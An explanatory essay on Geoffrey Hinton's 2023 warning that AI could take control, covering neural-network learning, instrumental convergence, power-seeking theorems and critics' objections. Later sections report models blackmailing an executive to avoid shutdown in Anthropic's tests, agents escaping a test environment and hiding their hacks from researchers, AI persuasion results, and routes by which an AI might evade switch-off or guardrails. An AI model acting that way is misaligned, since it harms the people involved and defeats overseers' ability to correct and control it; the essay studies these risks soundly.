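# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 account of how AI could take control from humanity

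## What changed Hinton's mind in 2023 about digital and biological intelligence?

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research underlies modern neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units, and they learn by changing the strengths of the connections. Hinton spent about three decades as a professor at the University of Toronto, working in a field that most researchers considered mildly interesting at best, according to *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023). In 2012, he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Google bought their company the next year for $44 million. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024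 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

In May 2023, Hinton left Google and began to warn that AI more intelligent than people might take control from them. He argued that digital machines learn and share knowledge better than brains do, that an AI with goals will find control useful for nearly all of them, and that such an AI could get control by manipulating people. Only the first claim was new to him in 2023, and it made him see the danger as close.

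### How a neural network learns

A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Hinton's usual teaching example is a network that decides whether a photograph shows a bird. He gave one version on 3 May 2023 at EmTech Digital, an *MIT Technology Review* conference (machine transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*). A colour photograph 100 pixels square enters the network as 30,000 numbers. One unit might have large positive weights from a column of pixels and large negative weights from the column beside it. The inputs cancel if both columns are equally bright, but the unit switches on if only the first is bright, so it detects edges. Units in the next layer respond to combinations of edges, such as two that meet at a point (perhaps a beak) or a ring of them (perhaps an eye or a fridge knob). A layer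 above that responds to a beak and an eye in the right positions.

Nobody could set all those weights by hand, so training starts with random weights, and the network at first gives a photograph of a bird something like a 50% probability of being a bird. One way to improve the network would be to raise a single weight slightly, run a few hundred photographs through the network, keep the change if the answers improved, and move on to the next weight. Hinton told Mounk in an October 2025 podcast, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that this would work if you kept at it for billions of years.

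Backpropagation does the same job for every weight at once. The algorithm takes the gap between the network's output and the right answer and works backwards through the layers, using calculus, to find how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

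With a billion weights, backpropagation is about a billion times faster than testing each weight separately. Language models such as GPT-4 learn the same way, but they are trained to predict the next word of a text instead of a label such as "bird", so nobody has to label the data. Hinton did not invent backpropagation and corrects interviewers who suggest that he did. In the 1980s, he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that it could learn useful internal representations of words, using a toy language model with 112 training examples.

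### Leaving Google

Before 2023, Hinton thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, as he told Cade Metz of the *New York Times*. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), a report on a talk he gave there, puts his earlier estimate at up to a century. He also told a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, that for fifty years he had assumed that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better.

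The *Times* published Metz's interview on 1 May 2023, reporting that Hinton had left Google. The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter to the suggestion that he had left to criticise the company. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly. A few days later, he told Bennett and Cuevas of PBS that Google had not silenced him, but that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves.

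Hinton resigned partly because of his age, which the popular story of a frightened scientist sounding the alarm leaves out. At EmTech, two days after the *Times* piece, the first reason he gave was that he was 75, his memory had got worse and he forgot things when he programmed. A year later, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he said he would have retired then anyway. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says he had always planned to stop at 75 and timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the *Times* on 1 May. He dates his alarm to the beginning of 2023. Around March he began talking to others who were scared, including his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse, and they encouraged him to go public.

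Accounts of Hinton often confuse two public letters from spring 2023. The March open letter called for AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Hinton did not sign it, though some reports list him as a signatory. He told the *Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. At EmTech he gave a more substantive reason, saying that a halt might be rational but that competition between companies and between the United States and China would prevent it, so it was "silly to sign petitions". At the end of May he did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was consistent with his earlier decision because the statement did not call for a halt.

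### Mortal computation

Hinton's change of mind came out of his last years at Google, when he was trying to run neural networks on analog chips, which would use far less power than digital ones. A digital computer stores each weight as a number and uses energy to do exact arithmetic with it. On an analog chip, the weight could be the conductance of a physical component. A voltage across the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add together. But no two chips are exactly alike, so a network would have to learn to use the quirks of its own chip, and its weights would be useless on any other.

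Hinton called this "mortal computation" in a December 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. The paper mainly proposed a learning rule that such a chip could use. Backpropagation needs an exact description of the calculation the network has just performed, which is not available for an analog chip with unknown quirks. The forward-forward rule replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network runs once on real data and once on false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights to make its activity high for the real data and low for the false. On the small problems in the paper, the rule ran somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised a little less well. Hinton still presented mortal computation as attractive, and perhaps as the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

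Hinton was still enthusiastic about the energy savings when Rothman met him in 2023. He told Rothman that each machine would have to be taught separately, but its power consumption would fall from about a megawatt to 30 watts. But he had by then concluded that the savings might be worth less than what a mortal machine gives up.

Hinton's fullest short statement of the argument is his abstract for "Two Paths to Intelligence", a lecture he gave in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, which appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital computers need a lot of power and precise manufacture because every machine must carry out the same instructions in exactly the same way. This uniformity lets anyone copy a set of weights to another machine and get the same model. Hinton calls digital intelligence immortal because the model can run on another computer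 if one breaks. An analog machine can pass on what it has learned only by teaching a younger machine, which adjusts its own weights until its outputs match those of the older one.

People are in the analog position. Hinton told Thompson that when a speaker produces sentences, the listener has to work out how to change the synapses in their own brain so that they might have said the same thing. At EmTech he gave the example of quantum mechanics, which Brown also reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Someone who has learned a lot of quantum mechanics has a long and painful job getting anyone else to understand it, because one brain's connection strengths would mean nothing in another brain.

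Identical digital copies have a shortcut. Each copy processes different data and works out how its weights should change; then all the copies apply the average of those changes. A made-up example with one weight and two copies shows what this achieves:

- Both copies start with the weight at 0.50. The data that copy A sees would fit best with a weight of 0.90, and the data that copy B sees with a weight of 0.40.
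- The learning rule moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the best fit. Copy A computes a change of +0.04 and copy B a change of −0.01.
- The average is +0.015, so both copies now set the weight to 0.515.

Measured by squared error, the best single value for the two sets of data together is 0.65, and 0.515 is exactly a tenth of the way there from 0.50. Each copy now has the value it would have if it had seen all the data itself, though it saw only half. Because the copies are still identical, they can repeat the process. If they had kept their separate changes, their values would be 0.54 and 0.49, and after enough such steps across many weights, A's changes would no longer have helped B.

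Hinton says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average. A spoken sentence of 20 words carries far less, about 100 bits. That estimate is illustrative and not Hinton's, and it assumes that English carries roughly one bit per letter once you allow for how predictable it is. One exchange between copies then equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping.

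That comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. Much of what the copies send is redundant, since copies that read similar text compute similar changes, and a sentence can convey more than its bits suggest to a listener who already knows the subject. But the gap is so large that making it a thousand times smaller would not change the conclusion.

Hinton repeated the argument in Toronto on 27 October 2023 and in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford on 19 February 2024, both times under the title "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" His wording was bolder than at Cambridge, where he had said only that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". In Toronto, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023), his best guess was that the machines would take over,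 and he hoped he was wrong. At Oxford, as Gardels quotes him, he said that shared learning lets chatbots learn "thousands of times more than any one person".

### Is it a better learning algorithm?

The copying argument explains how digital machines might overtake brains. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, convinced Hinton that this was already under way. He told the EmTech audience about a puzzle he had given it. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised painting the blue rooms yellow. This solution is odd but works, and it requires some grasp of time and of what fading means. Hinton put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of 80 or 90, and its general knowledge far above anyone's. He also holds that such models understand what they read, which many dispute. He told *MIT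 Technology Review* that week, "I have suddenly switched my views", a remark that Taylor (2023) reprints in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*.

He backed this up with a comparison of sizes. All the figures below are Hinton's own, and rough.

| | Human brain | Large language model | Where he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 30 watts | about a megawatt, in training | Bennett and Cuevas, May 2023 |
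| Connections | 100 trillion | about 1 trillion | Bennett and Cuevas, May 2023 |
| General knowledge | one person's | perhaps 1,000 times as much | Coconote, May 2023 |
| Copies that can pool what they learn | none | 10,000, as an example | Coconote, May 2023 |
| Experience | about 2 billion seconds | trillions of examples | Mounk, October 2025 |

Hinton inferred that backpropagation may be a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses, because the model holds more knowledge than the brain with a hundredth of the connections. If his numbers are taken at face value, each artificial connection holds 100,000 times as much knowledge as a biological one.

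Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, criticised both of Hinton's reasons, the parallel copies and backpropagation, in a 2023 blog post called *Mortal Komputation*. Both look weaker on close examination than they did in Hinton's interviews, though to different degrees.

Hinton's claim that 10,000 parallel copies can get through 10,000 times as much data is correct, but it doesn't follow that they learn 10,000 times as much. In the worked example, two copies that averaged their changes did exactly what one copy would have done with all the data, and the same holds for 10,000 copies. Pooling saves time but doesn't increase what the algorithm learns from each example. It also has diminishing returns, because each copy's proposed change is a noisy estimate of the ideal one, and averaging 10,000 independent estimates cuts the noise only by a factor of 100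 (the square root of 10,000). The weights still take one step per round, however many copies contribute to it.

The sharing also happens only during training. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever one of them learned, which is true of copies being trained together. But the chatbots of 2023 had fixed weights once they went into service, so the other copies learned nothing from a conversation with one user. Rothman's profile counts this as an advantage of the brain, which keeps learning throughout life. A trained model can still be copied to 10,000 machines the next day, which is impossible with a physicist's knowledge.

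The claim about backpropagation is harder to defend. Nobody has a unit for how much a person knows, and a comparison of general knowledge mostly counts what people can write down. It leaves out what the brain's connections do for sight, balance and handling objects, and Hinton told Thompson in 2024 that AI was worst at physical manipulation. It is also hard to say that the brain's learning method is worse, because nobody knows how the brain decides which connections to strengthen. Hinton called that a "huge open question" in his conversation with Mounk.

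Language models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 150 million words (an illustrative figure, not Hinton's), while a language model trains on trillions. Because the brain manages with several thousand times less text, one could as easily argue that it has the better algorithm. The comparison is imperfect, since a second of sight delivers far more raw data than a word, but it shows that packing knowledge into few connections is only one way to be good at learning.

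Hinton answered this objection on the MIT panel in October 2023. He said that people who call the brain more efficient had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. When the undergraduate and a trained large language model learn the same new task, he argued, the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller. Both learn efficiently because they already know a lot.

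This is a good reply to the claim that neural networks can never learn from a few examples, but a weaker defence of backpropagation. A language model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt usually does so without changing its weights, so its speed there is weak evidence of how efficiently backpropagation set those weights. Setting them took trillions of words of text. The undergraduate's head start came from childhood and evolution, but evolution can't have supplied much of the detail, because the human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, far too few to set 100 trillion connections one by one.

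By October 2025 Hinton himself described the comparison differently. He told Mounk that backpropagation is very good when experience is plentiful and connections are scarce. The brain has the opposite problem, with about 50,000 connections for every second of life by his figures, so the two are "solving somewhat different problems". This position is easier to defend than calling one of them "better", and it weakens his warning less than one might expect, because a learner that wastes most of what it reads can still come to know more than any person if it reads thousands of times as much and every copy benefits.

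The position leaves digital intelligence dependent on a supply of data, but Hinton expects machines to make more of their own. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, already did this by playing against itself. It looked ahead to find which of its intuitive moves led to defeat, then adjusted its weights accordingly. Hinton thought mathematics could work the same way, because a system can make a conjecture, try to prove it and learn from the failure without being given examples.

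## Why would an AI seek control, and how could it take it?

A machine can know more than any person and still have no reason to act against people. Hinton explained where such a reason might come from in two appearances in the week he left Google, his EmTech talk and a PBS interview two days later. Put together, they make an argument in five steps:

1. People give an AI a goal and let it form subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help to reach the goal. In the PBS interview by Bennett and Cuevas, Hinton's example is someone who wants to get to the airport and so adopts the subgoal of getting a taxi.
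2. A taxi helps with few goals, but more control helps with almost all of them.
3. A capable AI will notice this quickly.
4. An AI with a perfectly reasonable goal may therefore decide to get itself a lot more power first.
5. If it is much smarter than people, it could get that power by manipulating them, and they might not realise what was going on.

The AI doesn't have to be conscious or hostile for any of this. When Bennett asked whether wanting power would require some form of sentience, Hinton said he did not want to confuse the two issues. He was clearer in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio interview from late 2023, where he said that a chess computer has a goal because it tries to win, even though it has no ego that thinks "I want to win". In the same interview, he said developers would let an AI form subgoals because it won't be effective otherwise. That premise has held up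 well, since AI agents now routinely break long tasks into steps of their own.

Hinton distinguishes the danger in the subgoal argument from the danger of bad actors, who might, for example, give an autonomous weapon the goal of killing Ukrainians, as he imagines Vladimir Putin doing. A bad actor's goal is itself harmful, but in the subgoal argument even an AI with a harmless goal could come to treat people as a problem because they might interfere with that goal.

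Step 4 is the questionable one. If control is useful, an AI has a reason to seek it, but that reason might be weak and outweighed by other things the AI cares about.

### Getting people to pull the levers

According to Hinton, an AI could take control mainly through persuasion. He said at EmTech that language models learn how people manipulate one another from "all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever wrote" (quoted by Brown). He compared the victims to a two-year-old who, when a parent asks whether they want the peas or the cauliflower, doesn't realise they could refuse both.

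This is why he thought isolating an AI from machinery and networks would not help. An AI that could not pull levers itself could get people to pull them. Hinton pointed out that a skilled manipulator can already "invade a building in Washington" without going there.

Hinton again pointed to persuasion when Scott Pelley asked him why people could not simply turn off a system that became malevolent. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he replied that such systems would be very good at convincing people, presumably including whoever held the switch. He ended the Romanes Lecture at Oxford by warning that "no one will turn it off", according to Lofthouse (2024), in *We Might Be Doomed, But It's Not a New Idea*. An AI might not need to persuade anyone, because Hinton also expects people to keep AI running for its usefulness in medicine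 and weapons.

The other route Hinton described is that an AI system might escape control by writing code that modifies itself, since AI systems can write programs and people will let them run those programs. When asked at EmTech why engineers could not build in guardrails, he compared the engineers to a two-year-old making rules for their father, who could probably live with the rules and still go where he wanted (Coconote has the full exchange).

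Both comparisons with small children assume a gap in intelligence that makes manipulation easy. They help a reader picture that gap, but they aren't evidence that an AI will be that much smarter than the people guarding it. Unlike a two-year-old, those people can also compare notes, require several signatures for a dangerous action, and use other AI systems to check what the first one tells them. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have to get past all of these safeguards, though it might need to succeed only once.

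### From a chess robot to a theorem

The subgoal argument was about fifteen years old when Hinton took it up. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He gave the example of a chess-playing robot in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk. The robot will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to acquire computers and energy, since these help with chess as they do with almost everything, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro also expected such a system to protect its goal from changes, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the current goal.

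The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that some aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in operation, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Hinton's "control" combines most of these aims.

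Bostrom also argued that giving an AI a small goal it can finish would not necessarily stop it from using extra resources. If the goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips, the AI could make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the AI would keep checking unless doing so had some downside or it had something better to do.

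In a toy example, an AI can choose A, which leads to one final outcome, or B, which lets it pick later from three others. A might be letting someone switch the AI off. The AI's goal is a random ranking of the four outcomes. In 18 of the 24 possible rankings, the best outcome is one that B leaves open. B is therefore the right choice for three-quarters of the possible goals, though none of them is about keeping options open.

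*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. It models an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. The agent's optimal policy is the way of choosing actions that collects the most reward. Its power in a state is, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many different reward functions. If each outcome in the toy case is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, A averages 1/2 and the best of B's three outcomes averages 3/4, so B carries more power. The theorem applies when one choice offers a copy of everything another choice offers, plus something more. The choice with more options is then the better one under most reward functions. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this structure.

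But the toy case attaches no penalty to gaining options, and gaining control over people would carry one. The table below subtracts a penalty from B's value, on the same scale from 0 to 1, and shows how often B is still the better choice. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Turner and colleagues.

| Cost of choosing B | B leaves 3 outcomes open | B leaves 99 outcomes open |
|---|---|---|
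| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 27% | 49% |

With three outcomes, a penalty of a quarter of the scale wipes out B's advantage, but with 99 it takes a penalty of nearly half. This fits *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal study which finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom likewise thought that acquiring resources would often not be worth the effort for agents without easy ways to do it. So a weak AI's good behavior is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, because grabbing power may not have been worth it for the weak one.

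We can conclude less about trained models from the theorem than people sometimes suppose. Developers train a model towards some goals and away from others, rather than picking its goals at random. If they could reliably train it to accept being switched off whenever a person asks, it would not matter that most other possible goals favour resisting. A trained model also need not have an optimal policy, and it may not be pursuing the reward used to train it. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later extended the result to a range of less-than-optimal decision-makers. Their result relies, roughly, on changes to the agent's goal being able to redirect it to different outcomes. Turner has since written on his website, turntrout, that he considers the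 optimal-policy setting "misleading as an alignment frame".

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues more broadly that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the conclusion people draw from it. Showing that an agent would usually rather not be switched off doesn't show that it would disempower humanity to prevent that. He seems right about what has been proved, but this leaves open how likely the stronger claim is, and Hinton raised it as a worry without claiming to have proved it.

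### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks people who fear that AI will seek control are projecting human nature onto machines. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In their view, people have that drive because they descend from social animals that competed for status and mates. Machines have no such ancestry, so they will have the drive only if somebody builds it into them.

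Hinton accepts most of the premise. At EmTech he said that evolution gave people the goals of avoiding injury, eating and reproducing, and that digital intelligences did not evolve and don't have these goals. But the subgoal argument requires only that an AI has some goal and can work out what would help achieve it, not that it wishes to dominate. Bostrom compares this to people filing tax returns, which they do because not filing would interfere with their other plans, even though they have no drive to do it.

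LeCun gave a better reply than the one about evolution in an online exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also in 2019. He said that a designer would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards. Omohundro's wording is consistent with this, since he described the AI drives he proposed as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". So the disagreement is about engineering. LeCun expects the safeguards to work, while Hinton told Rothman in the WNYC Studios interview that nobody knows how to give an AI goals that make it useful and also ensure that it never wants to take over.

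In the Oxford lecture, Hinton added an evolutionary argument. As Gardels reports it, competition between superintelligences will lead to survival of the fittest, in which those that grab the most resources become the smartest and the most aggressive win. On this account, AIs can come to seek control without reasoning their way to it, if some systems are slightly more acquisitive than others and those systems get more computing power and more copies.

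This is a clever answer to LeCun, but it works only if AI systems win resources by their own efforts, as animals do. At present companies decide which models get computing power, and customers influence those decisions by paying for the models they find useful. That could favour obedient systems over grasping ones, as farmers bred tamer cattle. The argument becomes much stronger if AI systems start to run businesses or armies with little supervision. Bostrom was less sure what competition would do. He thought powerful rivals complicated an agent's reasons for seizing resources in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

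### Do models adopt harmful subgoals?

In 2023 Hinton had little support for this beyond the argument itself. The best-known tests came two years later. eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* mentions an early one, in which a model facing replacement tried to blackmail an engineer about an affair it had learned about from an email.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a larger experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), with 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, the model ran a fictional company's email system and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the emails it learned that the company was changing direction, that an executive would shut it down at 5 p.m. that day, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96%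 of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the shutdown and the conflict over goals, the models did not attempt blackmail. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

To make blackmail tempting, the researchers put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. The percentages are therefore almost no guide to how often a model would do this in an ordinary office, and Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. The models may also have recognised a stock plot and followed it, but one result counts against that as the full explanation. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where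 it concluded it was a test.

Another result doesn't fit Hinton's argument well. In one variant, the emails said that the replacement model would have the same goal, so surviving would not help the old model achieve its goal. Some models still blackmailed the executive, though often less frequently. That looks more like a habit of self-preservation learned from human writing than a subgoal. The two might need different remedies, since developers could perhaps train away a habit more easily than a conclusion that any capable planner would reach.

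The 2026 incidents did not depend on a staged temptation. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that in July hundreds of AI agents got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that in September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. Hinton stressed that the agents had worked together and had hidden what they did from the researchers. This behavior is good evidence that models can adopt harmful subgoals nobody gave them, but weaker evidence that a harmless goal leads to such subgoals. By Hinton's account, people had told these agents to find a way to exploit a software flaw, so their assigned task was already close to breaking into systems.

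### Could they win control?

An AI could adopt a harmful subgoal but lack the ability to achieve it. None of the blackmail runs tested whether a real executive would have given in. The evidence on Hinton's fifth step comes mostly from persuasion experiments, in which researchers supply the goal and measure how well the AI achieves it.

The largest study is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and most talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Talking with a model shifted people's opinions about 40% to 50% more than reading a short message from it. The system the researchers had optimised most for persuasion shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. When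 the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, around 40% of the effect remained.

Those are large effects for a short conversation, but the models did not achieve them in the way Hinton had described. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than a point on average. The most effective instruction was to give the person a lot of facts and evidence, which worked better than methods drawn from psychology and campaigning. However, the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

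In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had participants answer quiz questions for money while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a cash incentive argued for a right or a wrong answer. Participants went along with the model 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The model was more persuasive even when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the participants money.

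Language models of 2024 and 2025 could already out-argue ordinary people over a few minutes. That advantage is far smaller than the one Hinton describes, which is like an adult's over a two-year-old. A person risks very little by changing a survey or quiz answer, whereas an engineer who gives an AI the passwords to a data centre risks a career, and colleagues may be watching. No experiment of this kind has tested whether a model can repeatedly persuade a trained and suspicious guard to do something like that over months. However, these models were much weaker than the superintelligence Hinton has in mind, and an AI talking to millions of people could look for those who were easiest to convince.

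Hinton had expected an isolated AI to talk its way out, but the agents in the July attack found a technical route. The attack shows that a barrier people trusted can fail. Taking control would require much more, because the agents would have to keep what they had gained after people found out and tried to take it back.

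## How sure was Hinton, and what did Andrew Ng object?

When Hinton began his warnings, he did not claim to know that a takeover would happen. In a CBS interview of 25 March 2023, while he still worked at Google, Brook Silva-Braga asked him to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable". He was worried largely about politics at the time, because a good outcome "needs everybody to be sensible" and he did not expect Putin to be. He thought general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and he could no longer rule out five.

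In May he was just as unsure about remedies, telling the EmTech audience that he had no simple solution and was not sure there was one. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) also quotes him comparing AI with climate change, which has an obvious remedy (stop burning carbon), whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and suggested on Twitter that developers carry on but put comparable resources into safety. He told a radio interviewer that an AI takeover was "conceivable" and "would mean the end of people" (Goodyear, *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*).

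On *60 Minutes* on 8 October, Scott Pelley asked Hinton why AI systems would want to take over. "I'm not saying it will happen," Hinton replied, according to CBS News' transcript of a 2024 repeat of the broadcast. He said it was not clear that people could stop such systems from ever wanting to take over. He could see no path that guaranteed safety, because people usually get something totally novel wrong the first time, and this time they must get it right. His main message was that there was "enormous uncertainty". He recommended a lot of awe and "a little tiny bit of dread", according to CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*.

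Hinton was unsure whether AI would take over, how it would happen and what to do about it. Doubt about whether it will happen weakens the warning. But on 27 October, less than three weeks after the broadcast, he told a Toronto audience that his best guess was that the machines would take over. This is consistent with being unsure, since a best guess can be wrong, but nobody could have told from the two remarks whether he meant 20% or 60%. Doubt about what to do makes the warning more serious, since a possible disaster with no known remedy is worse than one with a remedy. Ng pressed him on how a takeover would happen, which Hinton had said little about beyond manipulation and self-modifying code.

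### Why he gave no scenario

Hinton explained this most clearly in a June 2025 podcast with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said people have never had to deal with anything smarter than themselves, so anyone who claims to know just what will happen is "talking nonsense". He therefore considered LeCun extreme for expecting people always to stay in control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, equally so for being sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. He called his own odds a gut feeling. He has also compared forecasting exponential growth to looking into fog, in which you can see a year or two ahead and then nothing (quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*).

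This is a good answer to someone who demands a prediction. A club chess player facing the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing how, because anyone who could predict the program's moves could play as well as it does. But the player already knows that the program is much stronger and is trying to win, and people dispute both points about AI. So Hinton doesn't have to describe how a superintelligence would take control, but he does have to argue that AI will become that strong and will seek control, and he argued for both.

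The fog is a weaker excuse, since it hides good outcomes as well as bad ones. If nobody can see more than two years ahead, that counts against both Hinton's best guess and LeCun's confidence. A scenario also doesn't have to be a prediction. Security teams write out attacks they don't expect to happen in exactly that form, to find out which defences would fail, and Hinton could have offered a scenario in the same way.

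### Ng asks how it could happen

Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and the online teaching company Coursera. In 2015 he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*. He looked at the subject again because Hinton had signed the extinction statement. A week after the signing, in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng (2023) wrote that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He accepted that it carried other risks, including bias, job losses and concentration of power. The fears reminded him of old panics about cars and elevators, though he granted that this time prominent scientists shared them. Because he respected several of those scientists, he promised to talk to people who saw a danger and report back.

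Ng was asking about extinction, which is narrower than Hinton's main claim that AI could take control. AI systems could take control and leave people alive, so an argument that AI won't cause extinction doesn't show that it won't take over. Hinton had contributed to the confusion by saying that takeover would mean the end of people.

Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* describes a conversation the two men recorded that same month. They agreed that AI researchers need a consensus on the main threats, as climate scientists have on warming. Otherwise, Hinton said, people will pick whichever expert suits their agenda. Such a consensus would be hard to reach because AI researchers had no record of takeovers to check their views against, as climate scientists had with temperatures.

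Hinton and Ng also agreed that language models understand what they are saying, at least to some degree, and hoped that settling this question would bring researchers closer together on risk. But by the end of October the two were publicly on opposite sides, so their disagreement must have been about something other than whether the models understand.

### Does predicting the next word require understanding?

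In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said he had concentrated on the existential threat because many people dismissed it as science fiction, on the grounds that language models were just "stochastic parrots". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two others, and means that the models string words together without understanding them. Hinton thought this view was "deeply wrong".

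Hinton conceded to Pelley that a chatbot just predicts the next word, but he argued that doing so very accurately requires understanding the sentence. For example, the next word in "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because the suitcase was too" should be "small". If the second "suitcase" is changed to "trophy", the next word should be "big". Getting both right requires some grasp of which object goes inside the other.

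A model can't do this in general by looking up which words have followed which. If a 20-word sentence carries about 100 bits, as in the earlier estimate, there are roughly 10^30 plausible sentences of that length. Trillions of words of training text contain almost none of them, so the model has to handle sentences it has never seen. Hinton says it turns each word into features, patterns of activity that capture aspects of the word's meaning, and learns how the features of earlier words combine to predict the next one. He thinks brains do something similar and that this is what understanding is.

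He demonstrated this to Pelley with the house-painting riddle he had described at EmTech. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms but not the yellow ones, which would fade to white before the deadline. Its other points were that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources, and that the colour might end up slightly off as the old yellow faded, which Hinton said he hadn't thought of. At EmTech, he had reported a different answer, which was to paint the blue rooms yellow. Both answers work, which is some evidence that GPT-4 was not just repeating a stored solution.

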